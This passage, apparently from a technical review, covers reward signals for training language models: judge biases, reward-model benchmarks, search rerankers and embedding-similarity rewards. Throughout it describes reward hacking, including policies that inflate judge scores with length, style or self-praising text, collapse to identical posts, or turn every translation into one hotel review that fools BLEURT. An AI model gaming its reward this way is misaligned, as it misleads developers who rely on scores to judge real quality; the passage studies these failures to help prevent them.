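Fewer cycles can come with lower accuracy. Of the four prompts Liu and colleagues tried, the one with the fewest cycles (2.3% of groups) was also the least accurate, choosing the right response in 76.8% of the pairs it decided. The most accurate prompt reached 85.7% but produced cycles in 6.7% of groups. Liu and colleagues explain that a cautious prompt often returns a tie, which leaves fewer verdicts that can contradict one another. Policies trained on plain win rates from these two prompts scored 51.6 and 50.6, a difference within the spread between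 runs.

Yu and colleagues tried to make the judge itself more consistent by removing the verdicts that conflicted with an overall order, about a fifth of its training data. The share of responses in cycles fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but the judge's agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

### Length, position and model family

A judge that always preferred the longer response would be a poor one, even though its preferences would never form a cycle. Systematic errors like this matter more in training than random ones because they push every update in the same direction. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) lists three that earlier research found in language-model judges, which favour responses in certain positions, longer responses, and their own outputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adds a preference for style over substance.

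A judge's bias does more damage when the policy can exploit it. The policy can't control whether the judge reads its response first or second, so if the order is random, position bias only adds noise. Judging each pair in both orders reduces this noise. Xu and colleagues found that, with stronger judges, doing so reduced the effect of position bias by 17% to 44% compared with using one random order. But the policy does control length, headings, lists and tone, so it can learn to produce whichever the judge prefers.

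In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a baseline that prefers the longer response, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect response from the same model. It chose the correct response in 46% of pairs overall, 50% on competition mathematics and 31% on a set of programming problems. A ranker with a strong preference for length would therefore reward wrong programs more often than right ones.

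Reward models also tend to give higher ranks to answers from the model they were built on. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had many reward models rank the answers. Because the answers differed in quality, they compared the ranks across reward models. Reward models built on Qwen ranked Qwen's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Llama and Tülu, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when they separated the reward models by training data.

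A response can also gain a higher rank without being any better by including text meant to influence the judge, such as praise of its own reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a related case from commercial systems, where a program that automatically rewrote prompts to improve a judge's ratings began to copy the judge's phrasing.

*FairJudge* (2026) proposes a more general remedy, which trains the judge itself with GRPO and rewards it for giving the same verdict across evaluation settings. This suits position bias, since swapping two responses should not change the winner. It is less clear that it would fix length bias, because a judge can consistently prefer the longer response in either order.

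### When the score rises and quality falls

Overoptimization occurs when a policy exploits such errors for long enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and found that, with continued optimization, a reward model's score keeps rising while quality starts to fall, as judged by the "gold" standard the reward model stands in for.

The same thing can happen without any training, when a reward model picks the best of K responses. Suppose 30% of a policy's responses are correct, and 2% are wrong but contain an exploit that makes the reward model score them above any correct response. The chance that the chosen response is correct rises from 30% with one response to 71% with four and 81% with eight. With 32 responses, there is a 48% chance that at least one contains the exploit, and the chance of choosing a correct response drops to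 52%. The average score of the chosen response keeps rising as K increases.

Frick and colleagues found such curves in practice. They drew 32 responses to each prompt from four language models, on five benchmarks where a program could check the answers. On the programming problems, the accuracy of many reward models' choices rose and then fell as K grew. Several of those reward models were close to chance at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, and one, internLM2-7B-Reward, chose the correct program in 44% of pairs.

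Training adds a feedback loop, because when a rollout containing an exploit scores highly in its group, the update makes that exploit more common in the next batch. Ranking slows this slightly. In a group of eight, a single extreme score can earn an advantage of +2.65, while first place in an evenly spaced ranking earns at most +1.53, but the exploit still comes first every time. The damage can be large. Among the translation policies that drifted into English, the one trained with the pointwise judge lost nearly 58 points on translation into seven languages.

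The usual restraint is a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which limits how far the policy moves but doesn't change what the ranker rewards. Developers can also stop a run when quality begins to fall, but they need a more reliable measure of quality than the ranker to detect this, and they often use a ranker because they have no such measure. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead replaces the single score with a multidimensional preference model and calculates each advantage from the resulting vector. This may reduce the reward for an exploit that affects only one dimension, but every dimension still comes from learned preferences, so none is exact.

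### Why a high benchmark score does not guarantee a good reward

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled responses. Most test items in RewardBench 2 contain one good response and three bad ones, so guessing would score 25% on them. The best model Malik and colleagues list, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% across six areas. Its weakest area was precise instructions, where it scored 66.3% and most of the other leading models scored below 50%. A few lines of code could check one such instruction, "Answer without the letter u", exactly.

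Malik and colleagues then tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's usefulness. For 113 reward models, they measured how well each one picked the best of 16 responses from a single policy, on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation with RewardBench 2 scores was 0.87.

The scores predicted training results much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Five of the 17 show the pattern. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on the tests in the last column, which are not the same as those for the best-of-16 column:

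| Starting point of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, with flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

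Of the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues tested, the one with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking from 16 responses, but it barely improved the policy trained against it. A reward model they had deliberately spoiled by flipping preference labels improved the policy more. Among the nine reward models that shared the policy's lineage and had seen similar prompts, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the trained policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Benchmark scores below that range did predict worse policies, and the worst reward model, which scored 6.1, lowered the policy's score to 38.0.

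Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They count Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as different lineages, even though both descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training. A mismatch in prompts also hurt, though less. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5.

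The evidence for the lineage effect is narrow because it comes from one policy and three reward models that all began as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker drift penalty and found the same gap, but they did not establish its cause. One guess is that a reward model's preference for its own family's writing pulls the policy towards a different style. They also reported only the best checkpoint of each run, so their results do not show how much a policy would deteriorate with further training.

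Liu and colleagues' experiments offer some indirect support. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward model from another family, the Llama-based Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2, and the policy's Arena-Hard score rose only from 49.2 to 50.0. In a second run, the reward was the plain win rate judged by Qwen3-32B, which is from the policy's own family, and the score rose to 51.9. Family is only one of several possible explanations, because the judge was also four times the size of the reward model and compared responses in pairs, and the second run used a variant of GRPO.

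An earlier result is consistent with this. Frick and colleagues trained policies with different reward models and had users of Chatbot Arena, a public website, vote on the responses. Among the strongest reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce policies that did worse in the votes.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy's lineage and prompts, instead of downloading the finished model. This requires an extra training run, and developers still lack an easy way to choose among reasonably good reward models, since those in the matched group produced policies that performed almost equally well.

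### Search rerankers as rewards

A search reranker, which scores a document's relevance to a query, is appealing as a reward because it is fast and freely available. Rerankers show little sign of actively promoting irrelevant text. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) found that reranking reduced the share of completely irrelevant passages among the top three results from 2.12% to 1.29% and raised the share of highly relevant ones from 39.7% to 44.8%.

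Relevance leaves out most of what makes a response good. *Every Clause Counts* (2026) tested whether rerankers respond to instructions about a document's intended audience, keywords, format, language, length and source. On its main measure, RankZephyr, the strongest existing open reranker, scored 14.5, GPT-4o scored 33.5, and the paper's own system, which checks such properties directly, scored 50.9. GPT-4o scored only 7.4 on audience and 10.2 on length. Without such instructions, GPT-4o and the new system ranked documents almost equally well. Training a policy on a typical reranker's scores would thus do little to make it write for the right reader or at the right length.

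Rerankers can also score partial answers too highly. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) compared a standard reranker with one that writes out its reasoning before scoring. The standard version scored 19.7% of passages above 0.9 and another 11.4% between 0.1 and 0.9. The reasoning version scored 29.0% above 0.9 and almost none in the middle range, so partly relevant passages scored about as high as fully relevant ones. If the reasoning version served as a reward, an essay that answered half the question could score as well as one that answered all of it, and training would then not favor the complete essay.

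Rerankers also have trouble with answers that must be inferred. *Inferential Question Answering* (2026) tested five rerankers on passages that support an answer without stating it, and found that they improved the results only marginally. Fine-tuning the best one on the task made it perform worse.

Rerankers that read many documents together, as a group ranker does, can handle only a limited number at once. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), results improved as the reranker received more documents but levelled off or fell after about 30 on one test and 40 on another, possibly because the input became too long. *DeepSeekMath*'s groups of 64 rollouts would be well above both numbers.

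None of these works trained a policy against a reranker, so the harm in training is an inference from what rerankers measure. *Relevance Isn't All You Need* (2025) uses relevance as a filter. It prompts a language model to score each document's relevance, discard anything below 3, and also score the rest on balance, depth of reasoning and authority. If no document passes, the model returns nothing, whereas an ordinary ranking has no minimum standard. The additional scores are still a language model's judgments, so they could reintroduce a preference for length or style.

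## What does an embedding-similarity reward measure, and how is it computed?

An embedding-similarity reward measures how close a response is in meaning to a text that a developer chose in advance. Unlike a ranker, it doesn't require data on which responses people preferred, but it does depend on an encoder, whose training determines which texts count as close.

Older rewards of this kind counted shared words. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the weakness of such measures with the reference "people like foreign cars". The sentence "people like visiting places abroad" shares two words with the reference and gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.44. "Consumers prefer imported cars" shares only one word and gets 0.25, although it means nearly the same as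 the reference. Embeddings allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the exact words.

### From two texts to one number

The encoder splits a text into tokens and computes a vector for each one. A token's vector depends on the words around it, so "bank" gets different vectors in a text about rivers and a text about money. Pooling then reduces the token vectors to a single vector for the whole text. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), which adapted the encoder BERT for this purpose, tried three methods: keeping only the vector of a special token at the start, taking the largest value in each position across all the vectors, and averaging. Averaging is its default:

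v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Here h₁ to hₙ are the vectors of the n tokens. In a 200-token response, each vector has a weight of 0.5% in the average.

The last step compares the response's vector v with the reference's vector w:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. If the response's vector were (3, 4) and the reference's (4, 3), the numerator would be 12 + 12 = 24 and the denominator 5 × 5 = 25, for a cosine of 0.96. Doubling the response's vector to (6, 8) would leave the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on the vectors' directions.

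Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more. The popular small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produces 384. *Computing Embeddings*, from the documentation of the widely used Sentence Transformers software library, compares the model's embeddings of three sentences. "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!" have a cosine of 0.67. "He drove to the stadium" has a cosine of 0.10 with the first and 0.14 with the second.

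### How an encoder learns what counts as similar

These cosines are useful only because the encoder's developers trained it to produce them. The usual method is contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. One version in *Sentence-BERT* uses three texts at a time, an anchor a, a related text p and an unrelated text n:

loss = max(0, |a − p| − |a − n| + ε)

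The bars now stand for the distance between two embeddings, and ε is a margin. If the related text is 0.5 away, the unrelated text is 0.8 away and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.2. Training adjusts the encoder until the unrelated text is at least 0.5 further away than the related one.

According to its Hugging Face model card, the encoder *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* was trained on pairs of texts drawn from a collection of 1.17 billion, which included Reddit comments, questions with their answers, titles with their abstracts, and duplicate questions. Each training step took 1,024 pairs and computed the cosine similarity of every possible pairing, about a million in all. For each text, the encoder was trained to identify its true partner among the 1,024 candidates.

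For this encoder, "similar" therefore means roughly "likely to occur as a pair in that collection". The wrong candidates were random texts, presumably mostly about other subjects, so the encoder could usually find the partner by matching the topic. It had much less need to separate a correct definition of opportunity cost from an incorrect one, since both are far closer to a question about opportunity cost than a random Reddit comment is.

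Encoders trained on other kinds of pairs learn a different kind of similarity. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed a reward for Tibetan text, so they trained an encoder on Tibetan sentences and their Chinese translations. A translation has to keep a sentence's details as well as its topic. They report that this encoder separated meanings better, even within one language, than an encoder adapted on a single language. On a small set of sentence pairs with different degrees of equivalence, its cosine similarities followed the intended order. They kept the encoder frozen during reinforcement learning, so training the policy could not change what the encoder measured.

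### What happens to a long response

By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 processes only the first 256 tokens of a text and discards the rest. That limit is about 150 to 200 English words, based on Sentence Transformers' estimate that 512 tokens are equivalent to 300 to 400 words. A user complained in Hugging Face's *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json* that the software gives no warning when it discards text.

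With a 256-token limit, at least the last two-thirds of a 600-word essay on opportunity cost would have no effect on the score. Two essays with the same opening would get the same reward even if one of them ended in nonsense. GRPO gives every token the advantage of the whole rollout, so if the opening scored well, the update would also make the nonsense more likely. The limit also applies to the reference answer. A policy that writes out its reasoning before answering could fill all 256 tokens before the answer begins, but developers can avoid this by extracting the answer before embedding it.

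Raising the limit is not a good solution. Tom Aarsen, who maintains the library, replied to the complaint with a test on TREC-COVID, a search benchmark with long texts. The encoder scored 0.461 with 512 tokens and 0.472 with 256, on a measure of the top ten results where 1 is perfect. Its developers had trained it on texts of at most 128 tokens, and Aarsen argued that such models don't automatically generalise to longer texts. Developers can also bypass the limit by accident, because it doesn't apply when they load the same encoder through a more general library, as luciancap001 noticed in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*.

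The best search score in Aarsen's test, 0.597, came with a limit of 32 tokens. Search mostly requires identifying what a document is about, and a few words are often enough for that. A reward for essays has to reflect whether the argument stays sound to the end, so a developer needs an encoder trained on longer texts, or could split both texts into passages and compare those.

### BERTScore

BERTScore, the measure that Zhang, Kishore and colleagues introduced, skips the pooling step. It keeps one vector per token and matches each token with the most similar token in the other text. Averaging the best matches of the reference's tokens gives recall, which falls when the response leaves something out. Averaging the best matches of the response's tokens gives precision, which falls when the response adds something the reference lacks. For a reference x and a response y, with token vectors scaled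 to length 1:

Recall = (1/|x|) · Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

Precision = (1/|y|) · Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

F1 = 2 · Precision · Recall / (Precision + Recall)

Here |x| and |y| are the numbers of tokens. In an example with invented values, the reference is again "people like foreign cars", the response is "consumers prefer imported cars and fresh bread", and each word is one token. If the best matches for the four reference words are 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, recall is 0.85. If the response's first four words have the same matches and the three extra words reach 0.4 each, precision is 4.6/7, or 0.66. F1 is then 0.74.

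A single vector per text can't show whether a response omitted or added something, since both change the average. BERTScore separates the two, although a reward based on F1 merges them again. BERTScore's encoders are also trained differently. They have mostly learned to predict missing words in ordinary text, and they haven't been trained to judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

BERTScore soon became a reward for training summarisers. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) had combined reinforcement learning on a ROUGE reward with ordinary next-word training. Reinforcement learning alone tended to produce repetitive, less fluent text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2019) replaced ROUGE with BERTScore's F1. Its method subtracted the score of a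 baseline summary, generated by the same model, from each summary's score, much as GRPO subtracts the group's average.

On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each reward improved its own measure most:

| Training | BERTScore F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word training only | 62.77 | 29.46 |
| Then ROUGE-L as the reward | 60.11 | 33.89 |
| Then BERTScore as the reward | 66.93 | 30.96 |

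Training on BERTScore also raised ROUGE-L slightly, whereas training on ROUGE-L lowered BERTScore below its starting point. When Li, Lei and colleagues asked people to compare summaries from the BERTScore-trained model with those from a model trained on the mixed method, people found the BERTScore model's summary more fluent in 54.0% of cases and less fluent in 31.7%. The comparison may favor BERTScore, because Li, Lei and colleagues left out a step that Paulus and colleagues had used to prevent repetition when the trained model wrote its summaries. Without that step, 67% of the five-word sequences in the mixed model's summaries were repeats, compared with 22% for the BERTScore model.

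In one of their examples, the score fell about four times as much for an accurate addition as for a pointless repetition. The reference headline was "european finance ministers urge swedes to vote yes to euro". A summary that differed only in beginning with "eu" instead of "european" scored 96.6. Ending that summary with "euro euro" lowered the score to 95.1, while ending it with "adopting euro" lowered it to 90.4, even though the article mentioned adopting the euro.

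### Scorers trained on ratings

A developer can also train an encoder to judge a response against its reference. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, built such a scorer, called PrefBERT, from a 150-million-parameter encoder. It receives the reference and the response as one input with a marker between them. The encoder pools this joint input into one vector h, and a final layer turns the vector into a score between 0 and 1:

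score = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and w and b are learned weights. Li, Chang and colleagues trained the model on about 19,000 responses with references and quality ratings from 1 to 5. They converted each rating s to (s − 1)/4, so a 4 became 0.75, and minimised the squared error of the model's predictions.

Because both texts pass through the encoder together, each token's vector can reflect the other text. If the raters marked down essays that contradicted the reference's definition, PrefBERT could learn to do the same, which a plain cosine cannot. It could equally learn the raters' biases. PrefBERT therefore lies between a similarity measure and a reward model:

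| Scorer | How it compares | What its training taught it to predict |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per text | Encodes the two texts separately and takes one cosine | Which texts belong together |
| BERTScore | Encodes the two texts separately and matches their tokens | Missing words |
| PrefBERT | Encodes reference and response together | Quality ratings |
| Scalar reward model | Scores the response to a prompt without a reference | Which response people prefer |

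BLEURT, the learned translation measure that Yang, Cheng and colleagues tried as a reward, belongs in the same category as PrefBERT. Li, Chang and colleagues argue that ROUGE and BERTScore often give similar scores to clearly better and clearly worse long answers. GPT-4 did grade policies trained with PrefBERT higher than policies trained with either of those measures.

### Why the scores crowd together

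A cosine can be anywhere between −1 and 1, but most encoders' embeddings give cosines in only part of that range. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the geometry that encoders learn. For example, an encoder's embeddings might all point partly in the same direction. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and a component of length 0.9 in that direction. The shared component adds 0.9², or 0.81, to every cosine. The remaining parts can add or subtract at most 0.19, so no two texts could have a cosine below 0.62.

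The crowding also depends on the texts being compared. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 can give unrelated sentences a cosine near 0.1, as with the stadium sentence. But the rollouts in a GRPO group come from the same policy and answer the same prompt, usually in the same language and format. Four essays on opportunity cost will therefore tend to have similar cosines with a model essay, even if the encoder separates unrelated texts well.

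Suppose the four cosines are 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88. As with any near-tie, GRPO turns these small gaps into full-size advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. This is useful if the gaps reflect real differences in content, but if they reflect a choice between "cost" and "price", the policy learns that choice just as strongly. Versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation would give advantages of only −0.03 to +0.03, which limits the effect of small differences but may make learning from this reward very slow.

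### Two corrections

BERTScore's built-in rescaling has no effect under GRPO, because it shifts and stretches every score in the group alike. It averages the scores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline b, then replaces each score s with (s − b)/(1 − b). Zhang, Kishore and colleagues intended it only to make scores easier to read.

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, subtracted something that varies from response to response. They trained a policy to explain answers to questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams and compared each explanation with one written by a tutor. Because cosines between explanations were generally high, they also embedded a random set of texts from their dataset, averaged the vectors, and subtracted each response's similarity to this average text:

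R = 4 · [cos(response, reference) − cos(response, average text)]

The second term is large for generic text that could appear in almost any explanation. In this example, the similarities to the average text are invented:

| Essay | Cosine with reference | Advantage | Cosine with average text | Difference | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | −1.34 | 0.70 | 0.12 | +0.23 |
| B | 0.84 | −0.45 | 0.70 | 0.14 | +1.15 |
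| C | 0.86 | +0.45 | 0.74 | 0.12 | +0.23 |
| D | 0.88 | +1.34 | 0.80 | 0.08 | −1.61 |

Essay D is the most similar to the reference, but it is also the most similar to everything else, so it falls from first place to last. Essay B now ranks first because more of its similarity is specific to the reference.

The factor of 4 has no effect on these advantages. Pappone and colleagues chose it so that the reward would mostly lie between 0 and 1, which matters because they added it to other rewards, such as 1 point for a correct answer. Without the factor, differences in similarity would have changed the sum very little.

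With this correction, a perfect copy of the reference doesn't get the highest possible reward. If the reference has a cosine of 0.75 with the average text, a copy gets 4 × (1 − 0.75) = 1. The formula's maximum is 4 × √(2 − 2 × 0.75), or about 2.8, for an embedding that points further away from the average text than the reference does. There may be no readable text with such an embedding, and Pappone and colleagues found that their rewards stayed roughly within the intended range. Still, the formula gives the policy some incentive to exaggerate whatever makes the reference unusual.

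Zhang, Liu and colleagues used a different correction, a threshold t below which similarity earns nothing:

R = 0 if s ≤ t, and otherwise (s − t)/(1 − t)

The threshold t was set to the minimum adequacy that the policy had reached after a short round of fine-tuning on examples, so that reinforcement learning would reward only further improvement. With t at 0.85, the four cosines give rewards of 0, 0, 0.07 and 0.20. The advantages become −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63, so the policy no longer learns from the difference between the two weakest responses. With t at 0.80, all four cosines are above the threshold, and the advantages return to −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Under GRPO, the cut-off is therefore the only part of this transformation that affects the advantages, and it does so only when some responses in the group fall below it.

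The threshold t also sets a minimum standard, which a pure ranking lacks. If all four essays score below t, they all get 0 and the similarity reward has no effect on the update. The threshold has to suit the policy, because one that is too low does nothing and one that is too high leaves most groups with no signal. If only one response in a group passes, it gets the full advantage of a lone success, even if it barely passes.

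### What to compare the response with

The discussion so far has assumed that the reference is a good answer, such as the tutors' explanations in the Italian study. Good answers are the most informative kind of reference and usually the most expensive, because someone has to write or approve one for every training prompt.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues' design allows a developer to reward similarity between the response and the prompt, which requires no separate reference text. The score then mostly measures whether the response stays on topic, much like a search reranker's score. A copy of the prompt would receive the highest possible cosine similarity.

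The input is a more useful reference when the policy's task is to describe it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, trained a model to watch a film clip, describe what it shows and then speak a character's next line. They scored the description with CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space, using the highest cosine similarity between the description and any of several frames from the clip. A description can therefore earn a high reward by matching one frame well. Their alternative version scored each sentence against the frames that matched it best and averaged the results, so that every sentence affected the reward. They scored the spoken line with BERTScore, using the character's line in the dataset as the reference.

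When there is no correct answer, past successes can take its place. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a half-billion-parameter model to write posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. They gave each existing post 9 points per repost, 4 per reply and 1 per like, then subtracted the average for its author's recent posts. Next they rescaled the results into weights w, from 0 for the least successful post to 1 for the most successful. A new post y earns its best match among the old posts y′, after multiplying each cosine by the old post's weight:

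R(y) = max over y′ of [cos(y, y′) · w(y′)]

A new post with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to an old post of weight 0.3 would score 0.27 on that match. If it also had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the most successful post, which has a weight of 1, it would score 0.50 on that match. Its reward would be the higher score, 0.50.

The formula doesn't account for whether the two posts are about the same article, and a single viral post can distort it. If one post scored 500 and all the others scored between 0 and 50, the others would have weights of at most 0.1, so a perfect copy of one of them would earn at most 0.1. Krishnan and Evans used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which gave the unrelated sentences about weather and a stadium cosines of 0.10 and 0.14, so a new post unrelated to the viral one could earn as much as the copy.

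Their first training run, which used GRPO, went wrong within about 100 steps. Early on, the eight posts in a group received rewards between 0.21 and 0.48. By steps 80 to 100, the range had narrowed to 0.35–0.38. GRPO would still give a post at 0.38 an advantage of +1.51 and one at 0.35 an advantage of −0.76. Soon afterwards, all eight posts were identical, each consisting of the article's title and a link.

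Krishnan and Evans write that the policy had learned that identical responses are safe because they produce no update. This explains why the policy kept giving identical responses, but not why it started. It more likely started because they had added penalties for faults such as echoing the prompt, which a bare title and link avoided. They later found that several penalties together could outweigh the positive rewards, and reduced the penalties by 60% to 75%.

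An added penalty, based on the same kind of similarity, was meant to stop the policy from producing identical posts. It applied when posts in a group had cosine similarities above 0.9 with one another. The policy then wrote different posts but began to repeat phrases within each one.

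## How does embedding similarity fail when a model is trained against it?

Embedding similarity can fail to penalize a false response because the change that makes it false may hardly move its embedding. An exact copy of a good reference answer is also good, and it gets the highest possible cosine similarity. But a policy rarely writes an exact copy during training, so the reward has to rank responses that all differ from the reference.

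### Names, numbers and the word "not"

Suppose the reference is "Opportunity cost is the value of the next best alternative", and a response is identical except for a "not" after "is". Under BERTScore, the ten shared words match themselves at about 1, if we ignore the small effect of the new word on its neighbours' vectors. If the best match for "not" scores 0.5, precision is 10.5/11, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.98. A correct paraphrase whose words match at 0.85 on average scores only 0.85. If these two responses were the whole group, GRPO would push the policy towards the false one and away from the true one.

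Cosine similarity between whole-text embeddings has the same weakness, because encoders learn largely to match topics, and a sentence and its negation share a topic.

*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) used pairs of sentences whose similarity people had rated, and compared the first sentence of each pair with its partner and with its own negation. Among pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the negation's embedding was closer than the partner's in 51.57% of cases, averaged across the embedding models. Those partners were fairly close in meaning, so a reward based on the cosine similarity of such embeddings would often prefer a sentence's negation to a rough paraphrase.

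Developers can train an encoder on examples of negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) fine-tuned a sentence encoder this way, and the resulting cosine similarities had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ratings in a test set. The paper also fine-tuned BLEURT to handle negation. This training does not address wrong names or numbers. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* describes a trade-off between capturing topic and capturing negation, which makes it hard for one encoder to suit every use.

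Embedding models have even more trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question came with a correct and an incorrect answer that differed only in the number, in this case a 20% stake and a 5% stake. A model was right if it gave the correct answer the higher cosine similarity to the question. Across all the number formats tested, the models were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

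| Encoder | Integers up to 999 | One digit (8) | Four digits (3035) | Short decimals (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.4% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 53.7% | 62.5% | 52.3% | 69.2% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 52.1% | 62.0% | 49.1% | 74.2% |
| Average of all 13 | 51.9% | 55.9% | 50.0% | 62% |

The small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scored between 49.0% and 52.5% in all 18 formats. Encoders built from large language models did better on short numbers, but they did about as badly as the other encoders on four-digit numbers.

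This test is harder than a reward's usual task because it requires knowing that 20 is more than 15. A reference answer already contains the right number, so a response only has to match it. If two responses are otherwise identical, the one with the matching number will normally score higher. But when the wording also differs, a solution to the primes problem that copies the reference line by line and ends in 78 may have a higher cosine than a correct solution by another route.

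The vectors may still contain the numerical information. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* that GloVe and word2vec word embeddings accurately encode the size of numbers up to 1,000, and that BERT's embeddings are less exact. These are vectors for single tokens, and pooling them may lose some of that information. Even if a model trained on the vectors could recover a number, the few entries that encode it can have little effect on cosine similarity, which adds up agreement over every entry. Deng and colleagues recommend designing encoders to treat numbers differently from words. In the meantime, a developer who needs the right number can extract it and compare it exactly.

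Names cause the same problem. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* that "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have a high embedding similarity although they are different places. They came across this while building a reward called FLIP, which has a small language model guess the instruction from a response and scores how similar the guess is to the real instruction. An off-topic response gets a low score because the model guesses an instruction about the wrong topic.

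FLIP needs a similarity measure, and they compared word-level F1, which counts shared words, with seven alternatives, one of them in two sizes. Each measure had to pick the best of four responses on RewardBench 2, with four Qwen3 models taking turns to guess the instructions:

| Similarity measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word-level F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| BLEU and ROUGE-L combined | 35.3% |
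| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| BLEU (counts shared sequences of up to four words) | 34.9% |
| Similarity rated by Qwen3-32B | 31.8% |
| Cosine of RoBERTa-Large embeddings | 27.7% |
| Similarity rated by Qwen3-8B | 27.3% |
| Similarity rated by the model that made the guess | 21.0% |

Guessing would score 25%, and a measure can do worse than that because ties count as errors.

Word-level F1, the simplest measure, performed best, but this is weaker evidence against embeddings than it seems. It led BERTScore by only 1.3 points, and BERTScore was slightly ahead with one of the four models. The only whole-text cosine similarity came from RoBERTa-Large, which was trained to predict missing words rather than to compare texts. An encoder trained on pairs of texts might have done better. The texts were also short instructions, in which one name can carry most of the meaning.

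Word-count scores fall when a name is changed, but they also fall with harmless rewording, as in the earlier example about foreign cars. If the real instruction is "Plan a weekend in New York City", the guess "Plan a weekend in Los Angeles" gets a word-level F1 of 0.55, while "Suggest a two-day itinerary for New York City" gets only 0.46, although it is the better guess.

### Texts that score well against any reference

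A policy can score well without producing text close to the reference if some text scores well against any reference. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), Yan, Wang and colleagues found such texts by training translation models against six automatic measures, one at a time. The models translated between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions.

Their method, Minimum Risk Training, is older than GRPO but works in a similar way. For each source sentence x, the model proposes 12 translations, and training minimises

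Σ P(ŷ|x) · Δ(ŷ, y)

where P(ŷ|x) is the probability of a proposed translation ŷ, and Δ is its loss under the chosen measure when compared with the reference y. The sum falls as probability moves from low-scoring translations to high-scoring ones.

In one experiment, training an English-to-German model against BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. The model had begun to translate unrelated sentences as a German hotel review praising the location and the helpful staff. Two versions of the review, differing only in one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when the reference was the single letter "a".

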